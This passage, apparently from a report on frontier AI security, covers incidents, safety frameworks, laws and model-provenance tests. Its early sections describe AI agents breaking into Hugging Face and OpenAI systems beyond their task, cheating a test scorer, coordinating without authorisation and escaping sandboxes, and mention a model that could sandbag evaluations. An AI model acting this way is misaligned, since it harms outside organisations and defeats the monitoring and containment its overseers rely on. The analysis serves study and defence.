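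The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised by the lack of any network sandbox. He thought attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising given open internet access and disabled classifiers. His criticism of the precautions is fair, but the runs still provide evidence about propensity, because the agents left the intended scope in about 8% of them without being asked to. The runs provide no evidence about whether the agents could have broken out of a sandbox. AISI has since announced security changes to its evaluations.

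In the Anthropic case, which Help Net Security also describes, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. A configuration mistake had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. Containment failed because the intended barrier was missing. A much weaker model would have had the same connection but might not have been able to do anything with it.

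### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though OpenAI had blocked their access. They were working on ExploitGym with some safeguards off. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, and a smaller share came from Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one machine. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They downloaded four private source code repositories and private benchmark data, including one 731-megabyte file.

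The agents also attacked OpenAI. They took administrator control of an internal software service. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model gained control of a computing cluster and read 956 entries in a store of keys and other secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. OpenAI says they went looking for solutions, and its figures fit that explanation. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among these. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) focuses more on the software that scored the test. It summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents had developed a universal cheat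 within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated with each other without authorisation.

#### Did anyone lose model weights?

OpenAI's report lists source code, credentials and private data as what the agents took from the two companies. It doesn't list model weights, but OpenAI never states outright that none were taken. It is therefore accurate to say that OpenAI has reported no theft of weights, but not that it has confirmed that no weights were taken.

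OpenAI locked down the weights of the models involved by moving them to restricted storage, removing the available copies from their original research locations and beginning to change their encryption keys. These are sensible precautions after an intruder has read a store of secrets, and they don't show that the intruder copied any weights. The file sizes in the report are only somewhat reassuring. The 1.05-terabyte file in the earlier example would be about 1,400 times as large as the 731-megabyte file, and much harder to move unnoticed, but many useful models are far smaller.

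The outside investigation can't settle whether weights or source code were stolen. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not 19 July, when agents got deepest into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were also studying how the agents behaved, not checking what was taken.

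#### What the case shows about each measurement

The evidence of capability is strong. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used them against a real company's production systems, which is harder to dismiss than any benchmark score. But they worked as a group and shared tools and credentials, so the result doesn't show how far one agent would have got alone. They also had very large budgets, and OpenAI let some of them reason far more than its products allow.

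On *propensity*, the case shows that these models would attack outsiders without being told to, under conditions that made such attacks more likely. The models could become more likely to join in as the task got harder and as they reasoned more. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

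That is evidence that the models tend to cheat on tests, not that they were trying to free themselves or copy their weights. The distinction is only partly reassuring, because an agent that takes over a cluster to find an answer has much of the access it would need to take something else, such as model weights.

Containment failed over several weeks, partly through human error. Agents reached the internet without permission in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

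Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI says the improved monitoring it has since installed, which reads models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI designed it after learning what to look for, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, as the June alarm showed.

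Stronger sandboxes would have helped, and so would models less inclined to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI's results with Astra suggest that relying on models' good behaviour alone is no safer.

### Using a model to test its developer's defences

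A developer can also deliberately have a capable model attack the developer's own systems to measure how secure they are. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly, and that it was working towards having AI agents attack continuously as a red team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes models that search the company's systems for software flaws, configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections.

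OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide security sprint in which OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Of the models' raw findings, OpenAI identified 37% as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running copy of the affected software. Some tests failed because the copy lacked a component or had the wrong settings, so a finding that wasn't reproduced could still be real. OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% among findings that had been through this check.

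The number of flaws found is a poor measure of OpenAI's security. It would rise if OpenAI used a better model, searched more systems or let its security deteriorate. Individual findings are much more useful. If a model discovers that an ordinary account can open a weight file, the flaw is in the access controls. Under the replacement check, a weaker model might miss the flaw, but it would remain until someone changed the servers.

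Defenders also have an advantage over outside attackers, because they can give the model their source code and use the newest model before anyone else has it. Their tests therefore tend to be more thorough than an outsider's attack with the same model. The tests may still understate the risk from a thief who has stolen the code, or from an agent that already works inside the network.

An agent sent to attack a developer's research network may not stay within the scope of the test, so the developer needs to limit it too, preferably with controls the agent isn't testing at the time. The agent may also deliberately underperform. Astra could do this on evaluations without being noticed when OpenAI instructed it to. Nobody has shown that it does so unprompted in security work, but a developer can guard against this by secretly planting some flaws and checking whether the model reports them.

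### Why a failed attack gives weak assurance

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network that both Astra models broke into, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed only that the network could stop Sol, although taken alone they would have supported the prediction.

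Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Even so, one model's failure to break in doesn't show that the next model will fail, because AISI's experts knew the network in full and still misjudged how soon a model would break in.

A failed test can also be misleading about the *same* model. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping in each run. In a test of ten runs, all ten would fail about 90% of the time, and the developer might conclude that the sandbox was sound. If the developer then started 1,200 independent runs, at least one escape would be almost certain. Real runs aren't fully independent, though. They may all get stuck at the same barrier, which makes an escape less likely, or one agent may pass its discovery to the others, as happened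 in July.

The defences also change. OpenAI warns that small mistakes and combinations of unrelated changes often open gaps in a system that was secure when last tested.

Developers can get better assurance by assuming that an attack will partly succeed. They can give the testing agent a way past the sandbox and check whether the network controls still hold, as human red teams do when testing independent layers of security. The results should stay valid longer because they don't depend on the current model failing to escape the sandbox by itself. Developers can also use a newer, stronger model to test an older model's sandbox. They have no stronger model to test the newest model's sandbox, so that model's first runs need the tightest limits and people ready to stop them.

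## How safety frameworks turn a capability finding into a security requirement

Developers have to decide how well to protect a model before a break-in happens, so many have published a *safety framework*. The framework requires certain protections if a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of ability the developer has defined. The developer must have those protections in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, before it continues training.

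The capability result determines how strong the protection must be, and the developer needs separate evidence that the protection exists. A low score means only that the framework requires less protection, not that the weights are safe.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts the two kinds of evidence in separate documents. A Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protection works. OpenAI also dropped the shortcut of rerunning the capability tests with the model's safeguards on, which it now calls flawed. A low score on such a rerun might only mean that the model refused those particular questions.

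Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the triggers developers could use. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. An estimate of risk would be the most direct trigger, but developers can't yet make one reliably. Capability is easier to measure than risk and a more direct sign of danger than computing power, and it is the most common trigger for cyber risk. However, many thresholds depend on whether a model gives attackers "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what those words mean.

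### OpenAI's thresholds and its three sets of measures

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles that currently limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real attacks.

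A model at Critical lets attackers do things that have no close precedent, whereas one at High lets them do much more of what they already do. A model reaches Critical if it can use tools to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

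Neither definition mentions weights, which come in only through the protections a threshold triggers. OpenAI divides these into three sets:

- *Misuse safeguards*, such as refusal training and identity checks, limit what users can get from the model. Testers check them by trying to get round them.
- *Misalignment safeguards* limit what the model can do on its own. They include sandboxes, human approval of risky actions, and monitors that watch the model's behaviour. Testers can train a deliberately hostile agent and see whether the monitors catch it.
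- *Security controls* protect the model and the systems around it from intruders and insiders. They include encryption, restricted access and approval of important changes by more than one person. Outside auditors and red teams check them.

The High thresholds trigger different combinations.

| High capability in | Misuse safeguards | Misalignment safeguards | Security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
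| Cybersecurity | Before external release | Before large-scale internal use | Required |
| Biology and chemistry | Before external release | Not listed | Required |
| AI self-improvement | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

The biology row reflects a worry that novices could use the model to make known biological or chemical weapons. For the cyber row, OpenAI also warns that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might itself bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A model rated High in any category may therefore also need a report on misalignment safeguards if it can work that independently.

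A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when it helps the company's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Selling access to such a model isn't obviously dangerous, but OpenAI requires security controls at this point because it wants to make progress on security before a model can improve itself without people.

Only security controls appear in all three rows. This makes sense, because a thief who copies the weights escapes the misuse safeguards whatever the model is good at. A reader therefore can't infer from strong security that a model can hack, since one that writes excellent training code but can't break into anything could trigger the same controls as one that finds zero-days.

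The High security standard is a list of good practices under six headings, from threat modelling to auditing. The practices include layered defences, staff on call around the clock, checks on suppliers and regular outside audits. The standard doesn't mention weights by name or specify which class of attacker the defences should stop.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

Version 2 has no equivalent list for Critical. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

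OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It said it was introducing stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for weights, and pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

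OpenAI set new safety and security requirements for the large run, then restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began the release two days later.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until a Critical standard existed, but it paused only some of the work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. On a more generous reading, the framework requires OpenAI to specify a standard, not to publish one, and the requirements OpenAI introduced in August were that standard. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards reduce the risk enough for release under the framework, but outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI has described many measures without saying what level of protection would have been too low. It is clearer that the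 update OpenAI expected to make before reaching Critical didn't come in time.

As of early December 2026, version 2 still seems to be the latest full text of OpenAI's framework, so anyone checking the company's current rules has to gather them from blog posts. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI promised in its own post to "evolve" the framework. The post that designated Astra as Critical still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. In late September, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there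 to customers.

Those posts contain much more evidence about some protections than others. OpenAI lists misuse and unauthorised action by the model as the routes to severe cyber harm from Astra, and doesn't include weight theft. For misuse, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI describes its monitoring for misalignment, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This is a direct response to the alarm of June 2026, when the on-call team let a suspicious run continue.

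OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as protections against weight theft, but gives no test results for them. Readers can therefore see how much the refusals improved, but not how much harder the weights are to steal. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but OpenAI could say what kind of attacker its testers imitated without revealing how the defences work.

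The protections also differ in how they affect customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber features would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. Stronger security for the weights would not block this work.

OpenAI has since given a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber, the earlier specialist model, was rated High. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that the new model is rated High in biology and chemistry and below High in self-improvement. To use it, companies must have managed devices, multi-factor log-ins and tightly limited permissions, and individual researchers need identity checks and a physical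 security key. These rules are meant to keep the wrong people from using the service, although they resemble security controls.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has separate standards for protecting a model's weights (the ASL-3 Security Standard) and for limiting misuse of a running model (the ASL-3 Deployment Standard). It activated both in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model crossed a threshold, and the model's hacking ability was not the reason for the added security.

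Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the time, would have required the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard for a model able to automate a junior AI researcher's work. This matches the self-improvement row in OpenAI's table.

The policy was weaker on cyber capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's table of cyber thresholds includes Anthropic's definition, which covers greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. But version 2.2 of the policy treated this as a capability to be investigated and attached no fixed security standard to it. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without automatically triggering stronger protection for its weights.

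Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The company had pledged to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, but it no longer promises to do so if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The consequence of a capability finding is now less certain because it depends partly on what other companies are doing.

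Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind recommends protection at roughly RAND's SL2 for these models, and reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

Google DeepMind's levels are more informative than OpenAI's list, because readers can look up which attackers each level should stop. They can also see that SL2 is meant to stop skilled individuals but not crime syndicates or insiders, even though a syndicate would have an obvious use for a model that helps with severe attacks. Google DeepMind presents its levels as minimums for the whole field. A company could therefore do more, but one that did only the minimum might not stop some of the criminals with most to gain from stealing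 the model.

### How the law divides the matter

Laws on frontier AI similarly separate what a model might do from how well its developer guards it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company intends to comply with the European and Californian rules. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks a model can pose, with three tiers of capability, and covers the protection of weights in a separate chapter on security.

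The top tier uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but it can apply to much smaller harms. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would be well above the governance framework's minimum but far below the Preparedness Framework's.

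#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, turns these into separate commitments. The risk assessment includes cyber offence, meaning the risk that a model makes large, sophisticated attacks easier. Under the security commitment, which covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their defences are meant to stop.

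The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning resembles a marginal-risk argument, but a closed model might trail Kimi K3 on most tasks and still write better browser exploits. A company that compared only overall ability could then wrongly conclude that its weights needed no special protection. The exemption doesn't apply to the risk assessment, so the developer still has to consider what the model could do in an attack.

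#### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes their practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The act lets developers decide how strong those practices should be.

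Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. That part of the definition would not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack, though OpenAI's High threshold and the EU Code would both cover the ability involved.

The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. Under this provision, a developer wouldn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model's weights unless the theft led to death or bodily injury. This makes a lack of reported thefts even weaker evidence of security.

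#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition of a safety incident, which included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. The incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act brought it closer to California's. The original wording is still a useful template because it counts the theft of a dangerous model as a safety incident even if the thief hasn't used it yet.

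### Objections and replies

#### The security standards are vague

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can work out a security level from principles like those in OpenAI's list, and that the list lacks accountability. It calls the High standard "super vague" because a requirement to reduce risk sufficiently could apply to any level of danger.

Google DeepMind's framework names a level of protection without giving away the company's defences. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't justify leaving the level out, even if, as OpenAI could argue, detailed rules go out of date quickly and may help attackers. OpenAI's list also refers to established standards, such as ISO 27001, that outside auditors already know how to check, but a company can meet these standards without being able to stop an intelligence service.

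#### Developers mark their own work

OpenAI defines the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can reverse leadership's decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the July break-in at Hugging Face the most significant test yet of this oversight.

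Outside testing partly solves this problem, but it works better for capability than for protection. AISI and Irregular could test Astra because OpenAI gave them access to the model, and their results broadly support its high rating. To test how well the weights are protected, outsiders would need access to OpenAI's buildings, staff and internal systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use OpenAI's models to test its defences. This should find flaws that OpenAI's own staff would miss, but Cathedral is a partner OpenAI chose, not a regulator.

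#### Developers declare thresholds late, or only as a precaution

A developer that underestimates a model's capabilities will protect it too weakly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not in place for the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

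Developers can avoid this by acting before they are certain. In December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though new models could be High in cybersecurity, and its governance framework says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This is usually the right choice. If missing controls would do 50 times as much harm as unnecessary ones, to use an invented figure, the controls are worth having whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 2%.

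The drawback of a precautionary label is that it gives less information about the model. A model may be "treated as High" because testers found the ability, or only because they could not rule it out. Readers who want to know what the model can do need the test results behind the label.

Applying the label as a precaution is also harder at Critical, because the framework calls for a halt and not just stronger controls. This gives developers a reason to delay the label. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a formal designation for Astra, but it tightened its controls at the start of that period.

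#### A state may want the weights for other reasons

Cyber thresholds are based on how much harm a model could do in cyberattacks. A rival government might want the weights for other reasons, such as to save years of research, help its own companies catch up, or use the model in military planning. A model that was very good at designing chips but bad at hacking would be a valuable target, but it wouldn't trigger any cyber threshold. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally have no thresholds for how the most skilled groups might use a model.

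Defenders of the frameworks can answer that they deal only with severe harm and that companies already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. The second point is only partly convincing, because a company will spend up to what a theft would cost the company itself, and the loss to its country or the public could be much larger. Thresholds for AI research help more, because they require security for a model that would speed up a rival's progress even if it can't hack. They still leave out a model that a thief would want mainly for something else, such as the chip designer.

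A broader trigger might close that gap. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a late-2026 proposal for shared industry thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which reflects general ability rather than skill at any particular kind of harm.

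The proposal has practical problems. Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, so a developer might meet them without showing that its weights were any harder to steal.

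## Working out what was taken when a leak or break-in is reported

When a leak or break-in becomes public, investigators have to establish what outsiders obtained, and early reports are often vague about it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. The thieves took billing records, credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data". That last phrase could refer to losses as different as a table of test scores and a model that a customer had trained privately.

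### Five questions, in order

An investigator, or a reader of the news, can ask:

1. What left: weights, code, documents, credentials or a model's outputs?
2. By what route did it leave?
3. Who has it now?
4. Can the owner withdraw it?
5. Does the incident reveal anything about what the model can do?

What left comes first because each item leaves different traces and needs a different repair.

Records of outgoing traffic are most useful for ruling out the theft of a model's full weights. If the weights take up 525 gigabytes even at reduced precision, and only 40 gigabytes left the network during a break-in, the thieves can't have copied the whole model over that network. They could still have taken a smaller model, part of the large one, or all the company's source code. The whole model could also have been stolen if the traffic records have gaps or if somebody carried a drive out of the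 building.

Access logs record which account opened which file, which helps investigators separate what an intruder could have reached from what the intruder did reach. In May 2026, for example, METR, a research organisation that tests unreleased models for AI companies, accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases (METR, 2026). A bug in the tool could have let outsiders read unpublished results, including sensitive outputs that METR had put in the database by mistake. Attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time briefly tried the tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. METR considers it highly unlikely that they exploited it, picked out the sensitive transcripts and downloaded them without triggering a single error message. This explanation is more convincing than a bare statement that METR has no evidence of theft, because readers can see what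 traces a theft would probably have left.

If a suspicious file turns up elsewhere, such as on a download site, the developer can compare the file's hash with that of its own weights. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte produces a different code. If the hashes match, the file is a copy. A mismatch doesn't rule out theft, because a thief who stores the weights at lower precision changes the hash while keeping nearly the same model.

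Logs often also show how the item was taken, but finding out who has it is harder. When the thieves used accounts with an AI company, investigators can compare sign-up details, payments, network addresses and the timing and wording of requests. They may learn from these records that a thousand accounts are working together long before they learn who runs them. If the item is a file on a public website, anyone may have a copy.

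Whether the company can withdraw what was taken depends mostly on what it is. The company can cancel a credential or close an account, which cuts off the thief's access to the running model, but it can't recall a copied file or an answer it has already sent.

Most incidents reveal nothing about the model's capabilities. Exceptions include break-ins that a model carries out itself, as at Hugging Face, and leaks of detailed test results that outsiders can check.

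### Testing whether one model derives from another

Hashes can't identify a model once somebody has altered it, which is easy to do. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A *provenance test* checks for similarities that survive such changes.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently, for cases where the investigator has both sets of weights. The test uses the order of the hidden units in each network, which is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so similar units in two separately trained models would share positions only by chance. A copy keeps the original's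 order, even after a good deal of fine-tuning.

In outline, the test works like this:

1. The investigator measures how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. The investigator shuffles the hidden units of one model, which doesn't change its behaviour, and measures the similarity again.
3. The investigator repeats the shuffle many times, perhaps 999.
4. The investigator counts how many shuffled versions match the other model at least as well as the original did.

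If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely to match than any shuffled one. The test turns the count into a p-value, the probability of seeing so good a match by chance:

p = (shuffled versions that match at least as well + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

If none of 999 shuffled versions matches as well as the original, p is 1 in 1,000. An investigator who makes accusations only at that level will wrongly accuse at most 0.1% of independent models. The cut-off has to be strict when there are many suspects, because a 5% cut-off would produce about ten false accusations in 200 comparisons of unrelated models.

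Zhu and colleagues compared 21 open-weight models in all 210 possible pairs and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Only some of the pairs were related, so this is limited evidence about how often the test would miss a stolen model. A thief could hide the match by shuffling the model's units, so the researchers offer a second version that first pairs up units that respond to text in similar ways. This version loses the exact guarantee about false accusations, but in their experiments it still identified related models, even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

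The first version of the test can tell copied weights from distillation. Its guarantee about false accusations holds whatever data the models learned from, including another model's answers. A developer who distils a rival's model into a new one starts from different random numbers, so the new model's units end up in a different order. Its answers may closely resemble the rival's even though the test finds no match in the weights. If the developer had started from stolen weights and then trained on the rival's answers, the test should find a match.

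When the suspect model is available only through an API, investigators have to compare its answers with those of other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the models the same prompts and check whether the suspect's next token matches its supposed parent's significantly more often than it matches those of unrelated models. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were in fact derived. The largest models had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The share of flagged models that were correctly identified would also fall in a wide search where few of the suspects were derived from the parent.

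Comparing two models' answers can't reliably show whether one is a copy of the other or was distilled from it, because distillation is meant to make the answers similar. Similar answers would justify a closer look, but a claim that the weights were stolen would need a comparison of the weights or evidence from the developer's own systems.

That comparison is possible for some of the best-known suspects. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their own weights, so either company could test for a match privately. The US authorities accuse Moonshot of distillation, not of copying weights. That is consistent with such tests having found no match, but also with nobody having run them.

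### Anthropic's leaks in March 2026

Anthropic exposed documents and then, within days, source code. Reporters found one of the documents, a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, in an open data store. Nolan reports that the draft presented the model as larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus models. Closing the store could prevent further copying, but people would still know what they had already read.

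The draft was good evidence of what Anthropic planned to tell the public, but not that Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed, because an exaggerated announcement could have used the same words. Outsiders got better evidence in April, when AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed its 32-step range. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla also said that month it had used the model to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Meanwhile, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was dismissing Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". The tests could settle that argument, but the leaked draft couldn't, because it was part of the promotion.

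Leaked records of Anthropic's internal tests would have been more informative than a draft announcement, because staff rely on such records to make decisions.

The second leak was about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had apparently uploaded the original code to NPM, a platform where developers share software, instead of only the finished version that computers run. Working out what had leaked was easy because anyone could download the package and look inside. It contained scaffold code and no weights.

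Anthropic called this a packaging issue caused by human error, "not a security breach". Nobody broke in, but the code still became public, and artefact security includes preventing such mistakes. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that the greater concern was what the code revealed about Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes. Skilled attackers might use those details to work around the models' safeguards. Paz also thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, which Anthropic denies.

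An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in February 2025, and Anthropic had taken the code down. The repeat thirteen months later suggests that Anthropic removed the exposed files without fully fixing its release process.

The code contained further signs that Anthropic was preparing a new model, and Paz inferred that it might have a fast and a slow version. These were clues about Anthropic's product plans and didn't show how well the model could carry out cyberattacks.

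### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a few members of a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic had limited access to about 40 companies. According to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the users leaked the model, but the article itself, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes them using a model that stayed on someone else's servers.

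One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models and also supplies Anthropic. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* specifies that the group guessed the model's web address.

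Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* similarly reports that Anthropic had no evidence of the incident spreading beyond the vendor's system but was still investigating. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome. Outsiders still don't know how long the group kept its access or whether anyone else used the same route.

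David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group had reached Mythos, China had already done so too. The ease of the break-in makes it more likely that other people got in, but Lindner offered no evidence that anyone from China did. The vendor's account records would be better evidence of who else got in than the skill of the Discord group.

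The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, so its activity provided no evidence about the model's offensive capabilities. An attack on a company using Mythos would have provided some, but the way the group gained access would still have been a matter of security.

### METR's stolen key

The thief who targeted METR in March 2026 obtained a credential and used it to run models at someone else's expense. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a log-in page. The researcher had built the app largely with AI-written code, and a flaw in it silently switched off the log-in, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

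The attacker asked an agent on the server to reveal its API key, then used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits over the next three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR explains why nobody noticed sooner. Its evaluations regularly use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange error messages, its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the rejected requests, and the key had no spending limit. An organisation with heavy and irregular use may therefore find it hard to detect theft from volume, because a thief's use can look like a large experiment.

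Once staff realised that the usage did not come from any evaluation, they shut down the server, preserved a copy for analysis and replaced every credential on it. An outside security company, Calif, confirmed METR's finding that the attacker had taken only the one key, and cancelling that key ended the theft.

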